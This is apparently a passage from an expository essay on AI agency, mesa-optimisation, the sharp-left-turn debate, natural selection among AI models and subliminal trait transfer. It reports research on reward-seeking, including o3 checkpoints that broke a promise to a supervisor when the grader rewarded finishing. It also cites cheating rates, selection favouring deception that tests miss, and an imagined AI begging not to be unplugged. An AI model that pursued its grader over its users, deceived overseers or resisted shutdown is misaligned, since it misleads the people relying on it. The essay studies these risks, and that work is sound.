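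Even an accurate probe may find information that the model doesn't use. One of List's conditions for free will is that an agent's goals and beliefs make a difference to what it does. This suggests a stricter test, in which changing the goals or beliefs should change the action. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the numbers inside the model with those from a maze where the goal or the model's position was different. Doing this in one layer, at the points where the probes had found the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced the numbers in every layer at once, either where the model read the maze or just before it chose a move. Replacing everything where the model reads the maze is close to showing it a different maze. The model's behaviour is good evidence that it pursues the goal, but nobody has yet found the particular internal state that makes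 it do so.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. A mouse that runs toward a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it takes the same path in each case. If a second mouse is present and the first turns away from the cheese, the first may have a poor sense of smell or may be trying to mislead its rival. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

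Experimenters can narrow these possibilities by changing one thing at a time. They could feed the mouse first, or replace the cheese with seeds. The useless key was a similar test for the language model, and it revealed an attraction that the model's 99% success rate in those mazes would have hidden. Finer distinctions will always remain unresolved, but this is also true when we confidently attribute goals to each other.

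### Control without life

Tomasello compares artificial and natural agents by how they control their behaviour, not by whether they are alive. He recommends modelling AI on an evolutionary sequence that ended with people who share goals and coordinate through language. Developers of language models worked in nearly the opposite order, training networks on language first and later adding the tools, memory and loops that let a model pursue a goal.

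AI agents in 2026 perform many of the functions he assigns to his tiers of control. A coding agent that revises a program after a failed test is using feedback control. It can also write out two possible repairs and choose between them before editing any files, much as the squirrel chooses between two routes to a nut.

Earlier models were weakest at the tier that monitors and corrects decisions. Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised that its measurements were inadequate and built the tower anyway. To show why such lapses matter, Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of an agent that could get 98% of a cake recipe right and still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge instead of the oven. If an agent gets each step right with a probability of 0.98 and never corrects itself, it completes 50 steps without an error 36% of the time and 500 steps almost never. To complete 500 steps half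 the time, it can leave an error uncorrected in no more than about one step in 700. Agents that finish work that would take an expert hours or days must therefore be either extremely accurate or good at catching their own mistakes. They aren't yet fully reliable at either, since OpenAI's agents still needed a person's help with many of their longer tasks.

These agents have all three of Tomasello's individual tiers to some degree, if a tier is anything that does the comparing or monitoring. If a tier has to be a separate control system, it is unclear whether they have all three, because the same network proposes a step, compares it with others and checks the result. In either case, engineers could add whatever is missing without making the agents alive.

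The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* defines agency as pursuing goals autonomously over long periods, and illustrates this with a mouse that raids a pantry day after day. Its example of what AI can't do, navigating a government website to submit a grant proposal, now looks dated. The gap has narrowed less in managing competing goals. A mouse has to balance hunger against sleep, danger and the search for a mate, and nobody assigns it these goals. A language-model agent usually works on one task at a time, and its goal lapses when the task ends.

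### Agency and consciousness

None of these experiments tests whether a model feels anything. List treats agency as something that outside observers can establish by explaining what a system does, while consciousness means that there is something it is like to be the system. He sees no contradiction in a system that acts for reasons but has no experiences, or in one that has experiences but controls nothing. Evidence of agency would include finding new routes to a goal, giving up a task when its result loses its value, and having internal states that predictably change the system's behaviour when altered. Researchers don't agree on a comparable list for consciousness, and a model's own reports don't establish whether it is conscious.

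Debates about agency and about consciousness are easy to confuse because self-maintenance comes up in both. In *Position*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) imagine an AI that begs not to be unplugged and a premature baby in an incubator, with enough power for only one of them. They would save the baby. In their view, a living body that maintains itself is the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject, so switching off the AI harms nobody. This view rests on a metaphysical theory that many philosophers would reject, in which experience is more fundamental than matter. Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't imply that the AI isn't an agent.

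Jaeger moves from agency to consciousness more quickly. He argues that algorithms don't act as living things do, infers that they don't think as humans do either, and concludes that they can't become conscious as humans are. Each step needs its own argument. A person lying still and listening to music is conscious while doing very little, so a lack of action is poor evidence of a lack of experience. A chess program can defeat every human player, but hardly anyone takes this as evidence that it feels pleasure when it wins.

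## Whether training an AI resembles evolution

How autonomous a model is, on Dung's account, depends on whether its training is more like learning or more like evolution. So does a well-known argument that AI systems may end up with goals nobody meant them to have:

1. Natural selection shaped humans by favouring those with higher inclusive fitness, or success in passing on their genes.
2. Humans don't aim at inclusive fitness. They want things like food, sex and company, which used to go along with it, and many of them use contraception.
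3. Training shapes a model by favouring whatever scores well on a training objective.
4. A trained model may therefore come to aim at something other than its training objective.

The conclusion is only about what may happen, so one example from evolution gives it considerable support. Concluding that it probably will happen would require evidence that training resembles evolution in whatever produced this result in humans.

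### From learned goals to the sharp left turn

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, puts the argument in technical terms. The training algorithm searches for parameters that do well on the training objective. If the resulting model also searches, comparing possible actions by an objective of its own, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser. Its objective can differ from the training objective, and the difference may not show as long as both favour the same behaviour. The paper cites evolution as a precedent. Plants respond in ways that selection favoured without trying to achieve anything. Human brains, however, search for ways to get what people want, and few people want their genes to become more common.

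In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also used human evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI would rapidly master fields as different as physics and psychology, and the methods that had kept it aligned would fail at the same time. Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards, without becoming more concerned with inclusive fitness.

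In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI's goals to the human taste for sweet food. That taste led our ancestors to energy, but modern people can satisfy it with sucralose, which provides almost none. This would have been hard to predict from knowing only what selection had favoured. They expect a powerful AI's goals to be just as hard to predict from its training, and very unlikely to suit us.

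The claim about goals doesn't depend on the claim about sudden gains in capability. A model could acquire a bad goal over several years in which its developers had many chances to notice, or it could become far more capable within a month and still have the goals they intended.

### Two ways to match evolution with training

Some people who compare AI with human evolution liken training to evolution itself, and others liken it to what one person learns in a lifetime.

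| In humans | If training is like evolution | If training is like lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | The model's weights (its parameters) | The code that sets up the network and its training |
| Lifetime learning | What the model works out during one task | Changes to the weights during training |
| Culture | Notes and files that agents leave for later agents | The training data, much of it written by people |
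| Reward circuits in the brain | Whatever makes the trained model favour some outcomes | The training signal, such as a loss or a reward |
| Inclusive fitness | The training objective | What developers look for when they choose a training method |

Hubinger, Soares and Yudkowsky mostly use the first matching. Pope defends the second in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He points out that evolution works on two levels. Selection builds a brain with reward circuits, and the brain then learns from what those circuits respond to, which is not inclusive fitness.

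Whether we compare AI training to evolution or to learning within a lifetime affects how we explain someone's love of ice cream. If training is like evolution, humans were trained on the savannah, and their taste for sugar and fat misfired once ice cream was available. If training is like learning within a lifetime, a child ate ice cream, her reward circuits responded, and she learned to want more. Nothing misfired, because ice cream was part of her training. Pope therefore describes ancient and modern people as separate training runs rather than one trained system behaving differently in a new environment.

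The second matching is closer to how pretraining works. Each error directly changes the weights, which also store what the model has learned. Selection changes only the genome, whose three billion letters fit in less than a gigabyte. That is far too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. If this is right, most of a model's training counts as learning for Dung's purposes. But the first matching fits a released model quite well. Its weights normally stay fixed while the developer runs thousands of identical copies, and whatever a copy works out in one conversation is lost unless something saves it.

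The second matching still leaves the worry about goals. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, observes that if everything depends on the inner learning process, then a model's goals depend heavily on the details of its data and training conditions, which developers keep changing. He doesn't find this reassuring. Human reward circuits respond to sugar rather than fitness, much as a training signal can respond to passed tests rather than working software. The danger is then that developers reward the wrong thing, not that the model learns something strange from the right reward.

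### Why human abilities grew so fast

Pope's main target is the claim about sudden gains. He argues that for most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Only changes to the genome lasted, and selection made one small round of these per generation. Then humans began to pass on what they had learned through culture. Suppose that a brain makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes

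2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

in the time that selection takes to make one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of this, it keeps the equivalent of about 126,000 updates per generation, so Pope concludes that it advances roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution.

These are guesses, and an update in a brain is not equivalent to a generation of selection, which acts on many genes in many individuals at once. But the estimate would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude for evolution to have the higher count.

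Pope argues that human brains were already learning an enormous amount and that culture stopped most of it from being lost, so the leap in human abilities didn't require a sudden improvement in brains. AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. Pope says that to repeat the human leap for the same reason, a developer would have to build a second learner inside the first, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the first, and leave it unsupervised. He cites a two-level training method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner loop.

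He compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers might have to worry about fires, but they can't learn anything about fuel tanks from that company's accidents.

Part of this argument fits AI less well than it did in 2023. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, so a model may write many thousands of words between two changes to its weights. That ratio is still far below a billion to one, and training strengthens the reasoning that worked instead of discarding it all. However, Jan Kulveit, who earlier drew lessons for AI from convergent evolution, pointed out that if you explained something new to GPT-4 and then opened a new chat, the explanation didn't carry over. That resembles the loss Pope describes in animals. Agents that keep notes for later sessions avoid some of this loss, but nobody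 knows how much AI systems would gain if they could keep everything useful that they worked out.

Pope accepts that AI abilities could still rise quickly for other reasons. AI systems might speed up AI research, or collect new training data that makes them more capable. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study in advance. AI has begun to contribute to AI research on a modest scale, and OpenAI's agents already carry out some of the company's research tasks. Mowshowitz also cites the researcher Steven Byrnes, who noted that the language models of 2023 could not keep improving by themselves, as AlphaZero did at chess, but expected later models to do so.

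### Did other animals lack culture?

Kulveit disputes Pope's history, noting that animals pass on more than genes. Young animals copy their parents, beavers inherit dams, and mothers affect their offspring through hormones and microbes. About a tenth of the neurons in certain areas of a monkey's cortex respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do so, which may help it imitate. Kulveit argues that if preserving what brains learn were enough to cause a leap, many species that learn from their parents should have made one.

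Kulveit thinks something else may have changed in humans. Ideas may have begun to spread as a virus does once each infected person infects more than one other on average. A small increase in how well people copied one another could then have had a very large effect. Other hypotheses include competition to outwit rivals and selection for less aggressive people. He thinks we don't understand the human case well enough to use it as evidence for or against a sudden leap in AI.

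Pope replied that the other channels were full. Young chimpanzees may learn everything their mothers know about cracking nuts, but this gives each generation about the same advantage as the last. In simplified form, let *g* be the useful information that selection adds to the genome per generation, *c* the fixed amount that animals pass on by example, and *k* the amount that human culture adds per generation. After *n* generations, the totals are

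*gn* + *c* for other animals, and (*g* + *k*)*n* for humans.

On Pope's figures, *k* is about 100,000 times *g*, so *c* soon stops mattering.

This answers the objection that animals have culture too, but it doesn't explain why the human channel didn't fill up. Pope needs that explanation, because he says we can set evolution aside only if we understand what caused the human leap and know that the cause is absent from AI development. If a slight change in the brain caused the leap, a slight change in a model might conceivably cause one in AI. The human leap was also slow by our standards. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago.

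### How much evidence is one leap?

Mowshowitz thinks Pope goes too far in saying that evolution provides no evidence. If civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, we would surely be less worried about AI, so the actual history should raise our estimate of the risk.

In a comment on Mowshowitz's response, Pope put his case in terms of probability. Let *H* be the hypothesis that learning processes in general tend to produce sudden leaps. By Bayes' rule, observing the human leap multiplies the odds on *H* by

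*P*(human leap | *H*) / *P*(human leap | not *H*).

Pope holds that culture made the human leap almost certain whether or not *H* is true, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds of *H* barely change. Suppose someone gave *H* a probability of 20%. On Pope's view, they would still give it about 20% after considering the leap. If the leap was instead certain under *H* but only half as likely otherwise, the ratio would be 2 and the probability would rise to 33%.

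Pope's answer is valid if his account of the leap is right. But he devised that account after the event, and Kulveit gives good reasons to doubt parts of it, so the ratio should be somewhat above 1. Human history is weak evidence for a sharp left turn, and measurements of AI progress should count for much more.

Mowshowitz also thinks the remaining routes to rapid progress resemble human culture more than Pope allows. An AI that helps train its successor does something like what parents and teachers do. Pope accepts some similarity, especially when AI systems improve their own training data. But he adds that fast progress alone isn't a sharp left turn, which also requires alignment to fail.

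### Is inclusive fitness a goal at all?

Some critics object to the first step of the argument. Inclusive fitness is a measure of selection, and nothing in nature calculates it and adjusts organisms to increase it. Evolution therefore has no goal that humans could fail to meet. A training program, in contrast, computes a score that developers chose for a purpose.

Evolution has no wishes, and reward in reinforcement learning isn't a wish either. This is a good objection to describing humans as evolution's failed alignment project, but the argument comparing training to evolution depends only on the causal claim that selecting for one result can produce agents that pursue another.

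The critics also note that genes can spread very well in animals that don't care about spreading them, so people dispute whether humans do badly by the measure of fitness at all. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues that humans are an alignment success, since there are about eight billion of us and perhaps 200,000 chimpanzees. Even Kulveit, who finds the comparison between evolution and training fairly good, thinks evolution has kept the brains of nearly every other species mostly in line with fitness.

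On the other side, people in most rich countries have too few children to replace themselves, although they could afford more. Hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible. Mowshowitz observes that cultures that discouraged having children, such as monastic orders, used to stay small as a result. Culture now changes faster than one generation replaces another, so he thinks selection affects it less.

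Both sides have their facts right but use different standards. Cannell compares humans with other apes, while his opponents compare humans with what they could achieve if they tried. The second standard seems more relevant if one AI system becomes extremely powerful. Someone asked Cannell whether it would be a success if a single superintelligent AI cared about human welfare as much as a random person cares about maximising the number of their descendants. He said no, because there would be a fairly high chance of disaster, but he expects power to be spread among many AI systems, whose differing goals would partly cancel out and leave the concern for humans that they share.

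### What reinforcement learning taught o3

Researchers can test the claim about goals directly on models. In a well-known case from 2022, experimenters trained a game-playing agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right. This result supports the fourth step of the argument without relying on the comparison with evolution.

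Language models may also learn to pursue whatever is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness, a model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves the same way as one that tries to help its users.

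Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. In simple form, the measure is

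The measure is the share of answers in a style when the grader prefers it and users don't, minus the share in that style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't.

A positive result means the model agrees with the grader. The researchers mostly reported the difference in log-odds, so that a style that was already very common or very rare wouldn't distort the result.

The documents had to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since models often recognise such a conflict as a test. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please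 users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during one run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more. The results changed comparatively little across versions when the documents set users against the leadership, or either against European law. This suggests that training increased the model's attention to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

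Another experiment was about honesty. The model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who preferred honesty, and the other set reversed this.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
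| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only with graders that reward honesty would have thought that training had improved it.

The evidence is limited mainly to programming tasks and one training run, on versions of o3 that OpenAI did not release. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may be less general than the o3 results suggest.

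TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports how often current released models cheated in 25 scenarios from the company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while models from several other companies had rates above 10%. Low rates are good for users, but they can't rule out reward-seeking, because a model aiming for a high score will also avoid cheating if it predicts that the grader will catch it.

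The o3 results support the argument's conclusion, but in a way the human example doesn't suggest. Humans came to ignore what evolution selected for and pursue things that used to go along with it. The later version of o3 paid more attention to what its training rewarded, at the expense of what its developers wanted. Its closest human counterpart would be someone who thinks about inclusive fitness before every decision. So a model can also be misaligned because it aims too closely at its training signal.

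### Selection among behaviours

The mathematics of natural selection applies to reinforcement learning more exactly than the comparison with human history does. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let *z* be an individual's trait and *w* its number of offspring, with an average of *w̄*. If offspring inherit the trait unchanged, then

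change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. A second term, left out here, covers differences between parents and offspring.

In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at a task take the place of individuals, and reward takes the place of offspring. Suppose that a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and that 60% of these succeed, compared with 50% of the others. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by its success rate relative to the average. The covariance between thinking about the grader and success is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. Dividing this by the average success rate, 0.52, gives a rise of about 3 percentage points in the share of attempts that involve thinking about the grader, to 23%. After ten such rounds,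 the share is 61%.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on a toy model small enough to calculate exactly. The experimenters kept the rewards the same and varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good answers. The equation's predictions closely matched the trait's actual rise or fall. A trait can spread without contributing to success if it mostly occurs in attempts that succeed for another reason. Similarly, a useless gene can spread because it is next to a useful one on a chromosome, which biologists call hitchhiking.

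Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that training on more varied tasks with the same amount of computation will favour strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reached a similar result earlier with a simpler mathematical model, in which enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

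Training on more kinds of task gives less reinforcement to tricks that work on only one kind. For example, if developers divide 1,000 rounds of training equally among 10 kinds of task, such a trick gets 100 rounds of reinforcement, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only one. Working out what the grader will reward can earn reward in all 1,000 rounds either way, but so can working out what the user wants, so variety alone doesn't favour pleasing the grader over pleasing the user. Pleasing the grader has the advantage only when the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want, which gives developers a strong reason to correct their graders' mistakes.

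This work supports the evolution argument's claim about selection, that rewarding a result spreads whatever accompanies it, including habits that nobody intended. Researchers can measure this process in the models themselves, so they don't need to reason from human ancestors. The work doesn't show that training resembles evolution rather than lifetime learning, because the same equation could describe a rat that repeats the lever presses that brought it food. It also doesn't support the sharp left turn, a claim about how fast abilities grow.

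The toy model also exposes a weakness in reasoning from human evolution to language models. In the toy model, a trait that never appears in any attempt can't spread, however much reward it would bring. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, which Hamilton worked out only in the 1960s, so selection could not make aiming at it more common. A language model, however, is trained on text about graders, rewards and the wishes of its developers before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen an aim that no early human could have had, whether to do what the developers want or to get a high score.

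## Selection and descent among AI systems

Reinforcement learning selects among the attempts of a single model. A similar process may act on whole models, since people copy some of them many times, adapt others to new purposes and retire the rest. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection, none of which involves genes: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some kinds leave more descendants than others.

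AI models that anyone can download meet all three conditions for evolution by selection: they vary, they inherit traits, and some have more descendants than others. They differ in size, skill and how often they refuse requests. A developer who wants a legal assistant usually takes an existing model and trains it a little further on legal documents, which is called fine-tuning. The new model keeps most of the original's abilities. Some models have hundreds of fine-tuned descendants and others have none. Suppose 10 of 100 models never refuse a request, and developers make three fine-tuned versions of each of these but only one of each of the others. If the new versions refuse as often as the models they came from, 30 of the 120 never refuse, so the share of models that never refuse has risen from 10% to 25% in one generation.

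A company's next flagship model is a less obvious case of inheritance, because its developers may train it from scratch. But they still reuse network designs, data and training tasks, so it tends to resemble the last one. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, counts this as inheritance too. That seems right, since Price's equation requires only some resemblance between one generation and the next.

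### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues from two premises:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

Behaviour is selfish, in the sense used here, if it spreads the agent's own information, such as its genes or its design, at the expense of others, whether or not the agent has bad intentions. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, whether or not he has any notion of descendants. By this definition, a program that takes over a task and puts people out of work is selfish even if it has no information about those people.

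The premise about AI development depends on competition between firms. If one firm tells its agents never to break the law and another tells its own only to avoid getting caught, the second firm's agents have more options. They will often earn more, and other firms will copy them. A firm that has people check every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. An agent also stays in use longer if a business has come to depend on it and can't easily switch it off. Hendrycks adds that the pace of selection depends on generations rather than years, and that AI generations could become very short.

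The premise about selfishness has obvious exceptions, such as worker bees and people who help strangers. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms usually used to explain cooperation wouldn't protect us from AI systems much more capable than we are. Such systems would have reason to return favours only while people have something to offer. Kin selection favours helping relatives, and we are more closely related to cows than to any AI. If groups compete, groups made up only of AI systems may do better than groups slowed down by human members. He also doesn't trust highly intelligent systems to become moral by themselves, because they might know what is right and not do it. He thinks people can resist these pressures with better training incentives, artificial consciences and institutions.

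For now, people decide which models to copy, so one of the best ways for a model to spread is to be useful to them. Hendrycks accepts this but points out that merely appearing useful also works. Whether useful models or those that only appear useful spread depends on how well people can tell them apart.

### More and less Darwinian processes

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. They argue that so many processes meet these conditions that meeting them tells us little about whether the result will be selfish.

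Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who describes evolving populations along several dimensions, each a matter of degree. One is how accurately individuals are copied. Another is whether small changes in a trait make small differences to success or sudden large ones. A third is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. For example, an oak seedling's survival depends more on its own features when its deep roots get it through a drought than when deer happen not to eat it. Populations that score high on all the dimensions are the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution. Boudry and Friederich also consider how traits spread, how large the changes are and who does the selecting.

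| Dimension | Wild animals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with rare random errors | Usually exact; most changes come from further training |
| Inheritance | Almost entirely from parents | Also from competitors' published methods, data and model outputs |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Small in fine-tuning, large when developers adopt a new design |
| Reasons for success | Mostly the animal's own traits, plus luck | The model's traits, but also its price and its company's existing customers |
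| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich think who does the selecting matters most. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions just as wolves do, but breeders have selected many dogs for obedience, and owners often put down a dog that bites. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. Domestication doesn't make them safe, because breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army might want AI systems that are good at killing.

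On this view, Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI meets the minimal conditions for it, which dog breeding also meets, and then predicts the selfishness that blind selection tends to produce. Hendrycks anticipates this objection in an appendix, replying that developers who want to stay in business have little freedom to choose, so in practice their choices are part of natural selection.

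Boudry and Friederich accept his conclusion for AI systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without human control and competing for computing power. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection, which would make the process less Darwinian without improving the result for people.

### Competition without a careful breeder

Domestication is a reassuring comparison only if the people selecting AI systems can tell which traits they are selecting and have reason to care. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where safety has improved alongside competition. Passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous, and regulators investigate every crash. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security and contributed to its bankruptcy.

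But crashes are public, and the victims include the airline's own customers. If an AI agent wins contracts by misleading other firms, its owner may not find out or may not mind. Car exhaust is a closer comparison. Buyers had little reason to pay for cleaner engines because other people breathed most of the fumes, so it took regulation to make cars much cleaner. Boudry and Friederich count regulation among the pressures that shape AI, but they admit that a technology with so many uses is harder to regulate than a reactor, which can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways.

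They also admit that engineers don't understand in any detail how their models work, but answer that farmers bred plants for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This is true, but they also report that this breeding sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

Even careful selection can favour deception. For centuries, farmers have weeded barnyard grass out of rice fields by hand. They tended to miss the plants that looked most like rice, so some barnyard grass now closely resembles rice seedlings, without any plant having intended it. This bears on one of Boudry and Friederich's replies, which is that the argument from deception is circular because an AI system would hide its selfishness from developers only if it were already selfish. They also say that nobody has given a good reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting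 against it.

Developers who discard every model they catch misbehaving will keep both the models that behave well and those whose misbehaviour their tests miss. If they build new models from the survivors, misbehaviour that the tests miss can become more common. How much more common it becomes depends on how good the tests are and how often developers change them.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

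Hugging Face is a website where developers share models, and no single developer controls which models others build on. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed all 1.86 million models on the site and linked each one to the models that developers had recorded as its parents. One model from IBM's Granite series has 146 descendants over five generations. Only two of its 18 direct descendants have descendants of their own. Some other lineages run to nearly 40 generations.

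The researchers treated each model's metadata like DNA. This metadata is a short structured description that lists details such as the model's licence, languages and task. They scored two models as similar if their descriptions shared many terms, with rare terms counting for more. As expected, models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random. But two fine-tuned versions of the same model were more like each other than like their parent.

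Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, because each sibling would differ from the parent in its own way and the siblings would differ even more from each other. The result makes sense if developers tend to make the same changes. For example, if a parent model lists ten languages and two developers each make an English-only version, the two versions match each other but not the parent.

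Licences tended to change in a consistent direction. A model's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of about 320,000 cases. Laufer and colleagues could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes among them went the same way, mostly from commercial or restrictive licences toward permissive ones. Some of these changes may have broken the terms of the original licence. A model's documentation was also about half as long as its parent's, on average.

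Nobody planned these trends, which supports Hendrycks's point that many separate choices can produce an outcome no one chose, but they aren't clear evidence of natural selection. Selection occurs when models with some trait leave more descendants than models without it. The study mainly measured how descendants differ from their parents, which is a separate term from selection in Price's equation. A permissive licence could become common even if models that have one leave no more descendants than other models.

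The metadata also records what developers wrote about a model rather than how it behaves, and software fills in some of the documentation automatically, which could make siblings look more alike than they are. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that more than 60% of models on the site lacked information about their parentage, and proposed inferring it from their parameters. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses the same problem for language models, assuming that every model has one parent and none is missing. But developers sometimes merge two or more models into one, so a model can have several parents.

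### Inferring descent from what models write

Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep the parameters of their best models secret, so outsiders can examine only the outputs. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapted a method that geneticists use to compare populations. People can carry different variants of a gene, called alleles, and two populations are probably closely related if the same alleles are common in both. *PhyloLM* treated the opening words of a text as a gene and the model's continuation as an allele.

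They gave each model 128 openings, taken from collections of mathematics or computer code, and had it continue each one 32 times. They avoided famous phrases, because every model continues "May the force be with" in the same way. Since different models divide text into different tokens, they compared only the first four characters of each continuation. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities that two models give to a continuation, their similarity is

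*S* = Σ*P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ*P*₁² × Σ*P*₂²),

where the sums run over all the openings and continuations. The distance between the models is −log *S*.

As an invented example with one opening, suppose model A continues "The weather today is" with "sunny" 75% of the time and "cold" 25% of the time, while model B uses each word half the time. Then *S* = 0.5 / √(0.625 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89, and the distance is about 0.11. If the models never gave the same continuation, *S* would be zero and the distance infinite.

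Yax and colleagues tested the method on five models whose developers had published their ancestry, all descended from a model made by the French company Mistral. The method recovered the true tree with the mathematical openings, but with the code openings it got only the branches right and put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, it mostly grouped them by family.

The distances also helped to predict ability. The researchers fitted a formula to all the families but one and used it to predict the scores of the family left out. On average, the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in scores on six standard tests, so they are useful but can't replace testing a model directly.

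Similar outputs don't always indicate common descent. The method mixed up models from the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families, which different organisations had trained from scratch. Yax and colleagues point out that all three had learned from versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Convergent evolution poses a comparable problem for biologists, although it doesn't result from shared training data.

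### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

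Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why a shared starting point could matter. In simplified form, let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each parameter affects each output. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is a small positive number. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, we multiply it by Δ:

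Δ · *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ = *η*|*J*Δ|² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject, even numbers, can't move it away from the teacher and will usually move it closer. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that started with different parameters, because its *J* would be different.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling the teacher model to love an animal had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The student model learned a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of its acquired preference. Different models represent the same idea by different vectors, which would explain why a preference seldom passes between unrelated models.

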